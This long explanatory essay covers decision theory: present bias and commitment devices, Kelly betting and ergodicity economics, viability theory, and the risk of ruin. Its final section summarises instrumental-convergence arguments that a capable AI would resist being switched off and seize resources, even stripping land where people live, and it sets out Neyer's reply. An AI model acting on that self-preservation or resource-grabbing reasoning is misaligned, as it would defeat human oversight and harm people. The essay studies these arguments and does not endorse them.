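Tenenbaum describes a similar problem in which two cowards set out to find the Holy Grail, then learn that a killer rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit. Shifter decides that she doesn't want the Grail after all and goes home. Only Sticker violates the principle that people should take the means to their ends, but Tenenbaum thinks Shifter is still less than fully rational, because her cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever ends she might have. This criticism applies to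 the AI system on the lake only if it dropped its goal because of some comparable weakness.

People can easily drop a goal once they have made it hard to achieve. After the 102nd cut, the furniture maker may decide that he never much wanted a good sawmill, and his means will then fit his ends again. But he made those cuts while he still wanted the mill, so on Tenenbaum's theory he was irrational over those eight and a half years, whatever he wants now. If he had given up on the mill before the first cut, he would be more like the loggers who can always move on to another forest.

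## What if the agent's own preferences shift as time passes?

The furniture maker may stop caring about his sawmill once he has ruined it. Other changes of mind are more predictable. Someone plans in January to start saving for retirement in March, but in March they would rather spend the money and start in May, even though they have learned nothing new and their income is what they expected. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's preferences change so that it no longer wants to follow the plan it chose earlier.

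### Why plans come apart

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that people who are free to reconsider a plan generally won't carry it out, even if everything turns out as they expected. The exception is people who discount the future at a constant rate.

To see why, let *w*(*k*) be the weight someone gives to a fish *k* rounds away, with *w*(0) = 1. Today, a fish in round 2 is worth *w*(2)/*w*(1) times as much as a fish in round 1. When round 1 arrives, the first fish is one round away and the second is immediate, so the ratio is *w*(1). The person makes the same choice both times only if the two ratios are equal, which means *w*(2) = *w*(1)². The same argument for later rounds gives *w*(*k*) = δᵏ, where δ is a constant discount factor.

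Present bias breaks this pattern by giving the present extra weight over all later times. In the usual model, a benefit now has full weight and a benefit *k* rounds away has a weight of βδᵏ, where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the lake's owner has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.6, and must either strip the lake or take 50 fish every round forever. Stripping it today is worth 100. Conserving it is worth 50 for this round plus 0.6 × 75 for later rounds, or 95 in total, so the owner strips it.

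Suppose the lake is closed until next round and the owner decides today what to do when it opens. Every catch is now in the future, so β shrinks them all equally and doesn't affect the choice. Measured in fish at the opening, stripping is worth 100 and conserving is worth 125, so the owner plans to conserve. When the lake opens, stripping is again worth 100 and conserving 95, and the owner wants to strip it.

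An owner with the same δ but no present bias would conserve the lake at either time. A present-biased owner conserves an open lake only if β is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 2/3 here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments in which people and other animals prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, but switch to the smaller, earlier one when it is close. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, fits this behaviour better than a constant rate. But Podgorski notes in *Rationality and Time Bias* that researchers dispute how much of the switch comes from caring less about later rewards, since people may also doubt that those rewards will arrive.

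A person whose preferences reverse over time can lose money through trades that each look good. In one of Podgorski's examples, someone discounts tomorrow's pleasure by 50 percent relative to today's, but discounts pleasure in two days by only 33 percent relative to tomorrow's. On Monday they would pay a small fee to swap 6 units of pleasure on Tuesday for 10 on Wednesday. On Tuesday they would pay another fee to swap back, which leaves them with the original 6 units, minus two fees.

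This doesn't prove that only a constant discount factor is rational, because someone who foresaw the second trade would refuse the first. The argument also assumes that the person discounts the same way every day. If they became more patient on Tuesday and discounted the next day by only 33 percent, they would keep the Wednesday pleasure. Strotz pointed out that giving extra weight to a particular date needn't lead someone to change their plans either. If they look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, that extra weight can stay the same as the date approaches.

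### Three ways to face the same choice

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond contrasted naive and sophisticated choice, and in 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes they will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and picks the best option given that prediction. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out even if they later prefer something else.

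Suppose the lake is closed this round, and a neighbour offers to take it over permanently and give the owner 44 fish a round once it opens. The offer expires at the end of this round. If the owner refuses, they will choose next round between stripping the lake and taking 50 fish a round for ever.

| Outcome | Worth, judged today | Worth, judged when the lake opens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lake and conserve it | 125 | 95 |
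| Hand it to the neighbour | 110 | 83.6 |
| Keep the lake and strip it | 100 | 100 |

(All values are in fish at the opening.)

The naive owner refuses the offer, expecting to conserve the lake, but then strips it. This is the worst of the three outcomes by the owner's preferences today. The sophisticated owner foresees this and accepts the offer. The resolute owner refuses it and conserves the lake.

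Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a more familiar choice with the same structure. At 1 pm he would like to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. A sophisticated chooser never logs on. This avoids the worst outcome, spending thirty minutes, but gives up the best one, spending five, which only a resolute chooser gets without outside help.

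The argument for resolute choice is that it better satisfies the preferences the person has when planning and, in Pettigrew's example, the preferences they return to after logging off. But the resolute chooser has to log off at 1:05 pm while preferring to stay, and the lake's owner has to accept 95 when 100 is available. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it was once the best. He held that people can be in conflict with their later selves without being irrational, as long as they take the conflict into account.

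A defender of resolute choice can reply that the owner has a lake to strip only because their earlier self trusted them. If that self had expected them to strip it, the neighbour would now have the lake and the owner would have a payment worth 83.6. By the owner's present standards, it is better to be someone who conserves than someone their earlier self could not trust. But the earlier self has already trusted them, and stripping the lake can't undo that. Stripping is still worth five more fish than conserving. The reply therefore gives the owner a reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to conserve the lake once it is open.

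### Paying to restrict yourself

People who can't rely on their own resolve can use a commitment device, an arrangement that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Pettigrew's example is an app that logs him off after five minutes. The lake's owner could hire a warden today to enforce a limit of 50 fish a round. If the neighbour's offer is available, the warden is worth hiring for less than 6 fish a round. Without the offer, the owner would pay up to 10.

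Strotz regarded insurance policies and Christmas clubs, which were savings schemes that paid low interest, as commitment devices. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would use such devices more often if they knew their future tastes and opportunities. An owner who commits to catching 50 fish a round can't take on less debt or catch more fish in an emergency.

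Timing also matters, because if the lake is already open, the owner prefers stripping it to conserving it and doesn't want to hire a warden. Strotz observed that people usually schedule austerity to begin later, and that the US Army attracted recruits by offering them leave that started on the day they enlisted. He suggested letting people bind their future selves with restrictions that began only after a couple of years. That would protect a lake only if it could survive until the restrictions began.

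### A lake that is always about to recover

So far the owner has had only two options. Suppose they can now take any number of fish, with β and δ still at 0.6. A naive owner of a full lake takes 87.5 fish in the first round. The remaining 12.5 will double to 25, and the owner plans to stop fishing for two rounds so the lake can refill, then take 50 a round forever. This plan is worth 103.7 fish today, a little more than stripping the lake.

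In the next round the lake holds 25 fish, and the owner takes 12.5 of them. A fish left to double three times is worth 0.6 × 1.2³, or about 1.04 fish now, but a fish left to double only twice is worth 0.86. So the owner leaves 12.5 fish, the number that would take three rounds to fill the lake. The same happens in every later round, and the owner keeps catching 12.5 fish a round from a lake that could yield 50, always intending to start resting it in the next round.

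Foresight doesn't help this owner. A naive owner leaves the 12.5 fish only because of a false belief that the lake will refill. If later selves will go on taking 12.5 a round, leaving the fish is worth only 11.25 fish now, so a sophisticated owner with no commitment device takes them as well and empties the lake.

The naive planner can lose the whole stock when the resource is less resilient. *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* (2003) models a planner who fails to anticipate their own changes of mind, and so always intends to cut consumption but never does. If the stock is close to its minimum viable population and regrows at a rate within a certain range, it collapses without the planner foreseeing it. Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011) found that repeatedly recalculating the best plan from scratch can unintentionally push a fish stock so low that extinction becomes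 the best policy.

Both papers connect their models to the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery, and the 2003 paper also mentions Atlantic cod. The models show that changing plans could have caused such collapses. Showing that it did would require evidence that managers repeatedly planned cuts in the catch and then postponed them because their preferences had shifted. Managers' poor stock estimates could instead explain the collapse of the cod, and the anchovy's habit of gathering in groups could explain the collapse of the anchovy.

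The impatient owner, with a δ of 0.4, runs down the lake and approves of doing so whenever asked. The present-biased owner approves of running it down in the current round but disapproves of doing so in any other. A critic can therefore point to a conflict among the present-biased owner's own preferences without showing that people ought to care more about the future. This criticism is easiest to make of the naive owner, who keeps predicting that they will rest the lake despite the evidence of every past round, a mistake the sophisticated owner doesn't make.

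### Treating today's choice as a precedent

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people can restrain themselves without a commitment device by treating today's choice as a sign of what they will do later. *On Defecting On Yourself* explains the idea through a sober alcoholic tempted to have one last binge and quit tomorrow. If he drinks today, he has less reason to believe that he will refuse tomorrow, because he will be much the same person facing the same temptation. So the choice that seemed to be about one night becomes one between always drinking and never drinking.

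Suppose a drink brings 3 units of pleasure tonight and 4 units of discomfort tomorrow, and the drinker gives every later day 0.6 of the weight he gives tonight. One drink tonight is worth 3 − (0.6 × 4), or 0.6, so he takes it. But each later night of drinking is worth 0.6 × (3 − 4), or −0.6, to him tonight. If he expects a drink tonight to mean drinking on two or more later nights, he does better to refuse.

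The weak point is that tonight's drink may be evidence that he will drink on later nights without causing him to. If he is confident he will refuse tomorrow whatever he does tonight, he should drink. He may also find a reason why tonight doesn't count, such as a wedding. If he does give in, the same reasoning works against him, because he now has evidence that he can't hold out.

Precedent also needs later choices that it can affect. It might help a government keep to a catch quota, since breaking the quota once makes next year's promise less believable. It does little to protect a lake whose owner can take every fish in a single round, because later selves would have none left to conserve.

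### Selves that distrust one another

With β raised to 0.7, the lake owner's choice between stripping the lake and taking 50 depends on what they expect their later selves to do. If the owner trusts every later self to conserve, conserving is worth 50 + 0.7 × 75, or 102.5, which beats the 100 from stripping. If the owner expects to strip the lake next round, taking 50 now is worth only 50 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 100, or 92, so they strip it today. Either expectation comes true if every self shares it. One owner can therefore ruin the lake for the same reason that five patient fishers might, because nobody wants to leave fish for someone else, or for a later self, to take.

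*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* formalizes this kind of distrust. It treats an agent as a series of "temporal instances", one for each step. Each instance chooses an action based on everything the agent has done so far and has beliefs about how its successors will respond. The agent is "locally rational" if no instance could expect a higher reward by changing its own choice while the others stay as they are. This is a Nash equilibrium, like the one among several fishers, except that the players are one agent at different times.

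In the post's example, the instances keep to a strict and unrewarding routine because each believes that its successors would punish any departure forever. These beliefs are correct, so the agent is locally rational, although every instance would be better off under a different routine. The instances share one reward function with an ordinary discount factor, so present bias does not cause the problem.

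The lake can illustrate such a pattern. Suppose an owner with a constant δ of 0.9 takes 40 fish every round, although the lake could yield 50. Each self believes that if it took any other number, all later selves would stop fishing. Keeping to 40 is worth 400 fish, while taking 50 once and then nothing is worth 50, and stripping the lake is worth 100. So each self takes 40 and wastes ten fish a round. Any fixed catch from 10 to 50 is stable in the same way.

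This threat is as hard to believe as the fishers' threat to strip a shared lake after a breach, since the next self would have no reason to go hungry beside a full lake. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a strategy to be best after every possible history, including those that never occur. The post accepts that the threat is doubtful but describes this requirement as too strict, since people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them. It suggests that an agent's identity, such as being someone who never breaks a rule, may determine which threats the agent would carry out. A shared identity might also let successive selves trust one another without working out what each will do. The post offers no proof of either conjecture.

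One of its informal examples is closer to erosion. Dean thinks of himself as hard-working but stays up late to work, because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he slept. He knows his work depends on sleep, but he wears himself down anyway. The lake owner with a β of 0.7 does the same when they strip the lake now because they expect to strip it later. Both need a reason to trust themselves, and better information about fish or sleep would not help.

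Several users can compete with each other while each is also in conflict with their own later selves. *Variance strikes back* (2025) defines an equilibrium for such cases in which no agent gains by changing its strategy, given the others' strategies, and none of an agent's temporal selves wants to depart from that agent's strategy. On the lake, if all five users threaten to strip it after any breach, restraint is stable when βδ/(1 − δ) is at least 5. With β at 0.6, δ must be at least about 0.89, compared with 0.83 without present bias.

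Other people can also make self-control easier. *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (2016) finds that any equilibrium among present-biased players can be supported in a way that lets each player's successive selves agree on the best strategy, given what the others do. Such agreement isn't always possible for someone acting alone, perhaps because no rival will punish a lapse.

### When changing your mind is no fault

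People can also abandon a plan because they have come to care about different things. Pettigrew imagines someone who values their friends and volunteer work and would rather not be a parent, but who knows they would come to prefer parenthood if they adopted a child. The new preference would last, and it seems wrong to call it a lapse. Resolute choice has trouble with such cases because it would require someone who had planned their whole life at twenty to keep following that plan at fifty, whatever they had come to value. Pettigrew objects to giving the "dead hand of the past" so much control.

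One way to distinguish such a change from temptation is to ask whether the preference lasts once the opportunity has passed. Pettigrew's wish to stay on social media is gone by 1:31 pm, while a parent's love for a child normally continues. But the test can fail when the choice destroys what the person cared about, because an owner who has stripped the lake may adjust to life without it and feel no regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead judges a series of choices by how well it serves a person's "large-scale, ongoing concerns", and allows that someone who has changed too much may have none.

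Pettigrew prefers to have the choosing self use a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. In the lake example with β at 0.6, the owner values conserving at 125 and stripping at 100 when planning ahead, but at 95 and 100 once the lake is open. Conserving has the higher average as long as the earlier self gets more than a sixth of the weight, so the owner would conserve the lake even if the earlier self's values counted for much less than the present self's.

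Anyone using the method still needs a reason for choosing one set of weights over another. The method also assumes we can compare how much different selves value the same outcome. Strotz doubted we could do this easily. He described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", and thought weighing their interests raised the same problems as weighing those of different people.

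## What should an agent maximise if one failure can end everything?

An agent whose preferences never change can still ruin itself by always taking the bet with the highest average payoff. A few enormous wins can keep raising the average over all possible outcomes while nearly everyone who takes the bet loses.

### A bet that grows on average and shrinks in practice

Suppose someone with $100 can bet all their money on a fair coin, as often as they like. Heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average result of one toss is

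(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05,

a gain of 5 percent. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use this coin to show how the average can mislead someone who keeps playing.

Two tosses have four equally likely results: $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which is two gains of 5 percent, but three of the four are losses. In a long game about half the tosses are tails, so a typical player's money changes per toss by a factor of

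√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of 5.1 percent. After 100 tosses the average player has about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents, and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

Both calculations are correct. The first averages over many players at one moment, and the second follows one player through time. Peters and Gell-Mann note that the average can matter to people who pool their money in a large group. Even three players can be enough here. If they toss separate coins and split the total equally after every round, their money typically grows by 1.6 percent a round.

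A lone player can get a similar benefit by holding some money back. Someone who stakes a quarter of their money each time multiplies their total by 1.125 after a win or 0.9 after a loss, and typically gains 0.6 percent a toss. Someone who stakes half typically gains nothing, and anyone who stakes more than half typically loses money.

### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much to stake. Take an even bet, in which a player wins or loses the amount staked, and suppose the player wins 60 percent of the time. A player who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many bets, the logarithm of wealth therefore grows per bet by

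*G* = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

*G* is largest where its slope is zero, which is when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*). This gives *f* = 0.2. For an even-money bet won with probability *p*, *G* is largest at *f* = 2*p* − 1.

| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 39% | 7.8% | about 0 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
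| 100% | 20% | loses everything |

A player who wants the highest average wealth stakes everything on every bet, and has a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten bets. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018) calls the stake at which growth falls to zero the critical fraction, and any larger stake eventually ruins the player even when the odds are favourable. The Kelly stake also produces large temporary losses, so many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of it, such as half, which keeps three-quarters of the growth.

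In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2016), Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew came up heads 60 percent of the time. Winnings were capped at $250. In their simulations, anyone who consistently bet between 10 and 20 percent of their money on each toss had a 95 percent chance of reaching that limit. Only 21 percent of the players reached it, 28 percent went bust, and 18 players bet everything on a single toss.

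Some of the large stakes may have been sensible. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that players with money outside the game can have good reason to stake more than 20 percent of their balance in the game. On a single toss, someone with $25 in the game and $100 at home should stake the whole $25 by Kelly's rule, because it is 20 percent of their total wealth. But having money outside the game can't explain why some players staked everything on tails.

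### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly bettor almost always ends up richer in a long game, but denied that everyone should therefore bet that way. In expected utility theory, people assign a utility to each outcome and choose the option with the highest average utility. Kelly's rule is right for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. Samuelson (1971) argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* that a long series of bets doesn't make the rule right, or even nearly right, for everyone else.

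Logarithmic utility corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, whose utility is −1/wealth, does best to stake about 10 percent. If they follow Kelly's policy and stake 20 percent, each bet multiplies the average of 1/wealth by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which equals 1. So for them, Kelly's policy is no better than refusing to play, however many bets there are.

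They think this even though Kelly's policy usually wins. Someone who stakes Kelly's 20 percent has about an 81 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10 percent after 300 bets, and a 99.7 percent chance after 3,000. The cautious player cares more about the bad runs. If only 160 of 300 bets win, about the worst run in a hundred, $25 shrinks to $3 at the Kelly stake but grows to $41 at half that stake.

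Samuelson conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that someone who maximises growth will beat him with odds that approach certainty. This didn't persuade him because, as he had explained in *Risk and Uncertainty*, the improbable loss can still happen and can be very large.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) points out that Kelly's rule maximises median wealth and minimises the time to reach a large target. These are good reasons for people with those goals to use the rule, but the cautious player has different goals.

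### Growth over time as a standard of rationality

Peters and his colleagues want to replace expected utility as the starting point with an approach they call ergodicity economics. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in one copy. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, so they argue that its average across copies is irrelevant to a single player, who should ask instead how fast their own wealth will grow.

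The answer depends on how the gamble repeats. If heads always added $50 and tails always took $40, whatever the player's wealth, someone who could keep playing would gain about $5 a toss in the long run, so the average would be a good guide. When gains and losses compound, the growth standard gives the same choices as logarithmic utility, as *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledged in 2011. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) extends this match to a wider class of processes, each with its own utility function. Unlike expected utility theorists, Peters and Adamou hold that a person's circumstances determine the function, which implies that the same person should become more cautious when gambles start to compound.

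Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, even for a choice made only once, and the ranking makes sense even if nobody receives the average. The theory doesn't require anyone to accept the coin game either, since logarithmic utility was already enough to justify rejecting it.

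They also describe a choice in which the growth standard gives an absurd answer. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Under process A, each round divides their wealth by 1,000, so they end with almost nothing. Under process B, each round multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. More than 99.9 percent of the time, B leaves them with $10 million. But A has the higher average growth rate, because the rare disaster in B is so extreme.

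Peters could answer that his standard concerns long stretches of time, and over 100,000 rounds B will almost certainly bring disaster. But a person with three rounds has no reason to choose as if there were 100,000. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A above B for the same reason. Expected utility theorists can avoid this objection by choosing another utility function, whereas Peters and his colleagues derive theirs from the way wealth compounds.

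Peters (2020) answered the criticism in the same journal, and a similar dispute followed three years later. Matthew Ford and John Kay argued that ergodicity economics applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and that in those cases it merely repeats one version of expected utility theory. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* that uncertainty is still large where their model applies, and that the two theories make different predictions in experiments.

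### Do people become more cautious when gambles compound?

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested 18 people on two days. On one day the gambles added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied wealth. The players learned which effect each abstract image stood for, then made 312 choices a day. Their estimated risk aversion rose when gambles multiplied wealth, and came close to the values that maximise growth.

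Doctor and colleagues objected that the players received money only at the end, based on ten randomly chosen gambles, while the analysis treated every choice as if it were the only one. Compounding is also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid gambles they find unclear.

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed 81 people the actual numbers for the gambles. When gambles compounded, people under time pressure chose the safer bet more often than people without it, and so came closer to maximising growth. This may be because the people without time pressure had time to apply their training in expected values. Time pressure made no detectable difference when gambles added fixed sums.

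The best test so far is a preregistered replication by Skjold, Steinkamp, Peters and colleagues (2026), *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They analysed 58 people, who could see their wealth throughout and whose pay depended on every choice. The growth model predicts a relative risk aversion of 0 when gambles add or subtract fixed sums and 1 when they compound. The group estimates were 0.10 and 1.06, and all 58 became more cautious when gambles compounded. Personality still mattered, since people who were more cautious in one setting tended to be so in the other.

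This is strong evidence against the version of expected utility theory that Skjold and colleagues tested, in which each person applies one fixed level of risk aversion to their wealth in the game. A version that also counts people's savings does no better, because it predicts little caution in either setting over sums this small. But the result doesn't show that people think about the long run, because someone who feels that a halving cancels out a doubling would make the same choices. The experiments also can't settle Samuelson's objection, which is about what people have reason to do.

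### Averages and rates

Maximising the growth rate makes sense when wealth compounds. The lake's catch doesn't compound, because the lake never holds more than 100 fish, but its owner can also maximise something other than a discounted sum.

The long-run average is the total catch divided by the number of rounds, as that number grows without limit. Taking 50 fish a round averages 50. Stripping the lake averages zero, because the total stays at 100 fish while the number of rounds keeps growing. An owner who maximises this average will never strip the lake, and would spare even the slow-breeding whales that a patient investor would sell.

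The long-run average is flawed because no finite stretch of time affects it. An owner who catches nothing for 1,000 rounds and then 50 fish a round averages 50, the same as an owner who takes 50 from the start. Comparing running totals avoids this problem, because the second owner stays 50,000 fish ahead. Economists call this the overtaking criterion. *Treating the Future Equally* proves that, under two fairly general conditions, the best finite plans approach the plan that is best by this criterion as the horizon lengthens. On the lake, the best finite plan strips the stock only in the last round, so when there is no last round, the best plan is to take 50 a round for ever.

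Reward per unit of time is an agent's total reward divided by all the time it spends, including travel and waiting. Ecologists use this measure to study how animals forage. Suppose a fisher can strip a full lake of 100 fish in one round and then walk to another full one. If the walk takes half a round, the fisher averages 67 fish a round, more than the 50 a round from staying. If it takes three rounds, the average falls to 25. Stripping yields more fish per round than staying when the next lake is less than one round away, but only while there are full lakes left.

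The same measure can explain some choices that look like present bias. An animal that repeatedly chooses between 6 berries after one minute and 10 after two gets 6 a minute from the first option and 5 from the second. If a five-minute wait comes before every choice, the rates fall to 1 and 1.43 a minute, so the larger reward is better. The animal's preference depends on the delay, but it isn't dynamically inconsistent. When the wait ends, the animal still prefers the larger reward, because another wait will follow whichever reward it takes.

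### Which states can last for ever?

In viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, an agent must never cross certain limits, and plans aren't ranked by a total or an average. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the agent within those limits for ever.

Suppose the lake's owner needs at least *m* fish every round. With *h* fish in the lake, the most cautious choice is to take exactly *m*, which leaves *h* − *m* to double. The stock doesn't fall if

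2(*h* − *m*) ≥ *h*, or *h* ≥ 2*m*.

The owner must also leave at least 5 fish, so *h* has to be at least *m* + 5. The kernel is therefore every stock from the larger of 2*m* and *m* + 5 up to 100. If the owner needs more than 50 fish a round, the kernel is empty.

An owner who needs 30 fish each round can last forever with 60 in the lake, but not with 59. Starting from 59, taking 30 each round gives stocks of 58, 56, 52, 44 and 28. The owner meets the minimum for five rounds and fails in the sixth, but that failure was unavoidable from the start unless the owner took fewer than 30 in an earlier round.

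With a full lake, this owner can take anything from 30 to 70 fish and still be safe next round. Viability theory doesn't determine which of these catches to take, so it suits someone who knows what they can't do without but has no exact weights for everything else.

The method can also allow for bad luck if the owner knows the worst that can happen. Suppose disease may kill up to 10 fish just before each harvest. The owner who needs 30 must then start with at least 70, and no owner can guarantee a harvest of more than 40 a round. If disease might kill every fish, the kernel is empty, and the owner can only try to make survival likely.

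### A small risk, repeated

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of losing a dependency in each period, and cannot get it back, its chance of still having it after 100 periods is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 90 percent chance of keeping a dependency for 100 periods, an agent would need to cut the risk of losing it to about 0.1 percent a period. An agent that needs ten dependencies, each with an independent 1 percent risk a period, has about 1 chance in 23,000 of keeping them all for that long.

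A dependency that is being eroded can look safer than it is. Suppose one supplier has a steady 1 percent risk of failing each period, while another starts at 0.1 percent but a buyer's pressure raises that risk each period by 5 percent of its current level. The second supplier has an 81 percent chance of surviving 50 periods, compared with 61 percent for the first. Their chances are about equal at period 75, and by period 100 the second supplier's has fallen to 7 percent, compared with 37 percent for the first.

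Having a spare helps, but being able to replace what fails helps more. With two interchangeable suppliers and no way to replace either, a buyer has a 60 percent chance of still having at least one after 100 periods. If the buyer can replace a failed supplier before the next period, the chance is 99 percent. Both figures assume that the suppliers fail independently. If a tenth of each supplier's risk comes from something that would destroy both, such as a flood, the 99 percent chance drops to about 90 percent.

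The long-run average payoff is a poor guide when one failure can end everything, because it is zero for any plan with a fixed chance of permanent loss each round, whether that chance is 1 percent or one in a billion.

### When expected utility theory is enough

Expected utility theory can handle ruin as it stands if the agent applies it to whole plans and counts how a loss would affect its later options. Suppose a new way of fishing yields 60 fish a round instead of 50, but has a 1 percent chance after each catch of destroying the lake. The new method is better if the owner counts only the next catch. Over all rounds, with a discount factor of δ, the old method is worth 50/(1 − δ) and the new one 60/(1 − 0.99δ), so the owner should keep the old one if δ is above about 0.95. The AI assistant that could lose its user's goodwill faced the same kind of choice.

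The theory also needs a utility function that reflects how much the agent minds losing. If people value each extra dollar equally no matter how many they have, they should stake everything on the 1.5-or-0.6 coin each time, for any fixed number of tosses. They would almost certainly end up poor, even though they had calculated correctly. The theory also doesn't require ordinary people to be timid about repeated bets. Ross (1999) showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with it and quite usual.

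Two other difficulties remain. If the rounds never end and later ones count as much as earlier ones, the totals can be infinite, and the agent needs something like the overtaking criterion to compare them. If nobody can put probabilities on the dangers, as with a threshold that nobody can locate, the agent can't calculate an average utility. An owner who knows only that disease never kills more than 10 fish a round can't work out an expected catch, but can still work out that a need for 30 fish requires a stock of 70.

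## Would an AI that seeks power preserve the people and systems it runs on?

Every AI system in use today depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who work in them. Permanently losing any of these could end an AI. Some researchers nevertheless expect a very capable AI to gather resources at people's expense. Whether this would also destroy the AI depends on how much it still needs those people.

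This expectation comes from the thesis of instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out in an early form in 2008. He argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to keep themselves running, preserve their goals and acquire resources. For example, a system built only to make as many paperclips as possible would make fewer if someone switched it off and more if it had extra metal and energy. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to seek metal and energy, although nobody gave it either aim. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to intelligent agents with a wide range of goals.

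### Regions, resources and actions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the world into regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions can use up resources, produce new ones or change the region's state. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total.

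An agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that every optimal plan for such an agent still takes resources from the region if the region offers a "cheap lunch" and the resources gained let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. A cheap lunch is a series of actions that produces new resources and gives back whatever the agent put in, as a solar panel generates more energy than was used to make it. The result also holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

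In their toy example, each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values a region of four 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region of four cells. Using only the region it values, it can burn two cells to convert the other two, and ends with two 1s. If it burns all four neighbouring cells instead, it ends with four 1s. An agent that valued the neighbouring region at less than two 1s would still burn at least part of it.

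In the model, an agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking by force. This is Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer to Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who had argued that intelligent systems would behave well because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. An agent that can mine the asteroids can also strip the Earth, and will do so if that yields more resources than it uses. This is their answer to Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would ignore people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the sunlight on a square metre of land at roughly 10 million joules a day and the energy in the living matter on it at roughly 100 million joules, so burning the living matter would yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight. An agent would gain far more in the long run by covering the land with solar panels, but that would be no better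 for the people living there.

The theorem is weaker than the toy example suggests, because taking resources from a region doesn't always destroy it. In the example, the neighbouring region is ruined because burnt cells never recover, but an agent that takes 50 fish a round from a full lake also satisfies the theorem. Still, an agent that doesn't care about the lake itself has no reason to spare it once the agent needs no more fish, as is true of the fisher in the last round.

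### What the agent runs on

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the model leaves out everything that could go wrong for the agent. In the model, the agent knows everything about the world, exists apart from the resources it uses, and owns resources that never wear out. Neyer thinks each of these simplifications is harmless alone, but that together they hide the chance that the agent breaks down. A real AI runs on processors, cables and cooling pumps that fail. It needs technicians to replace them, manufacturers to make the parts and international trade to deliver them, and it can't see this whole chain.

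Such an AI has to judge which parts of the world it can safely use up. Protecting more than it needs to wastes some resources, but protecting too little may destroy something it can't run without. Neyer concludes that protecting too much is the safer mistake, and that supporting the people and organisations in the AI's supply chain is therefore likely to be a convergent means too.

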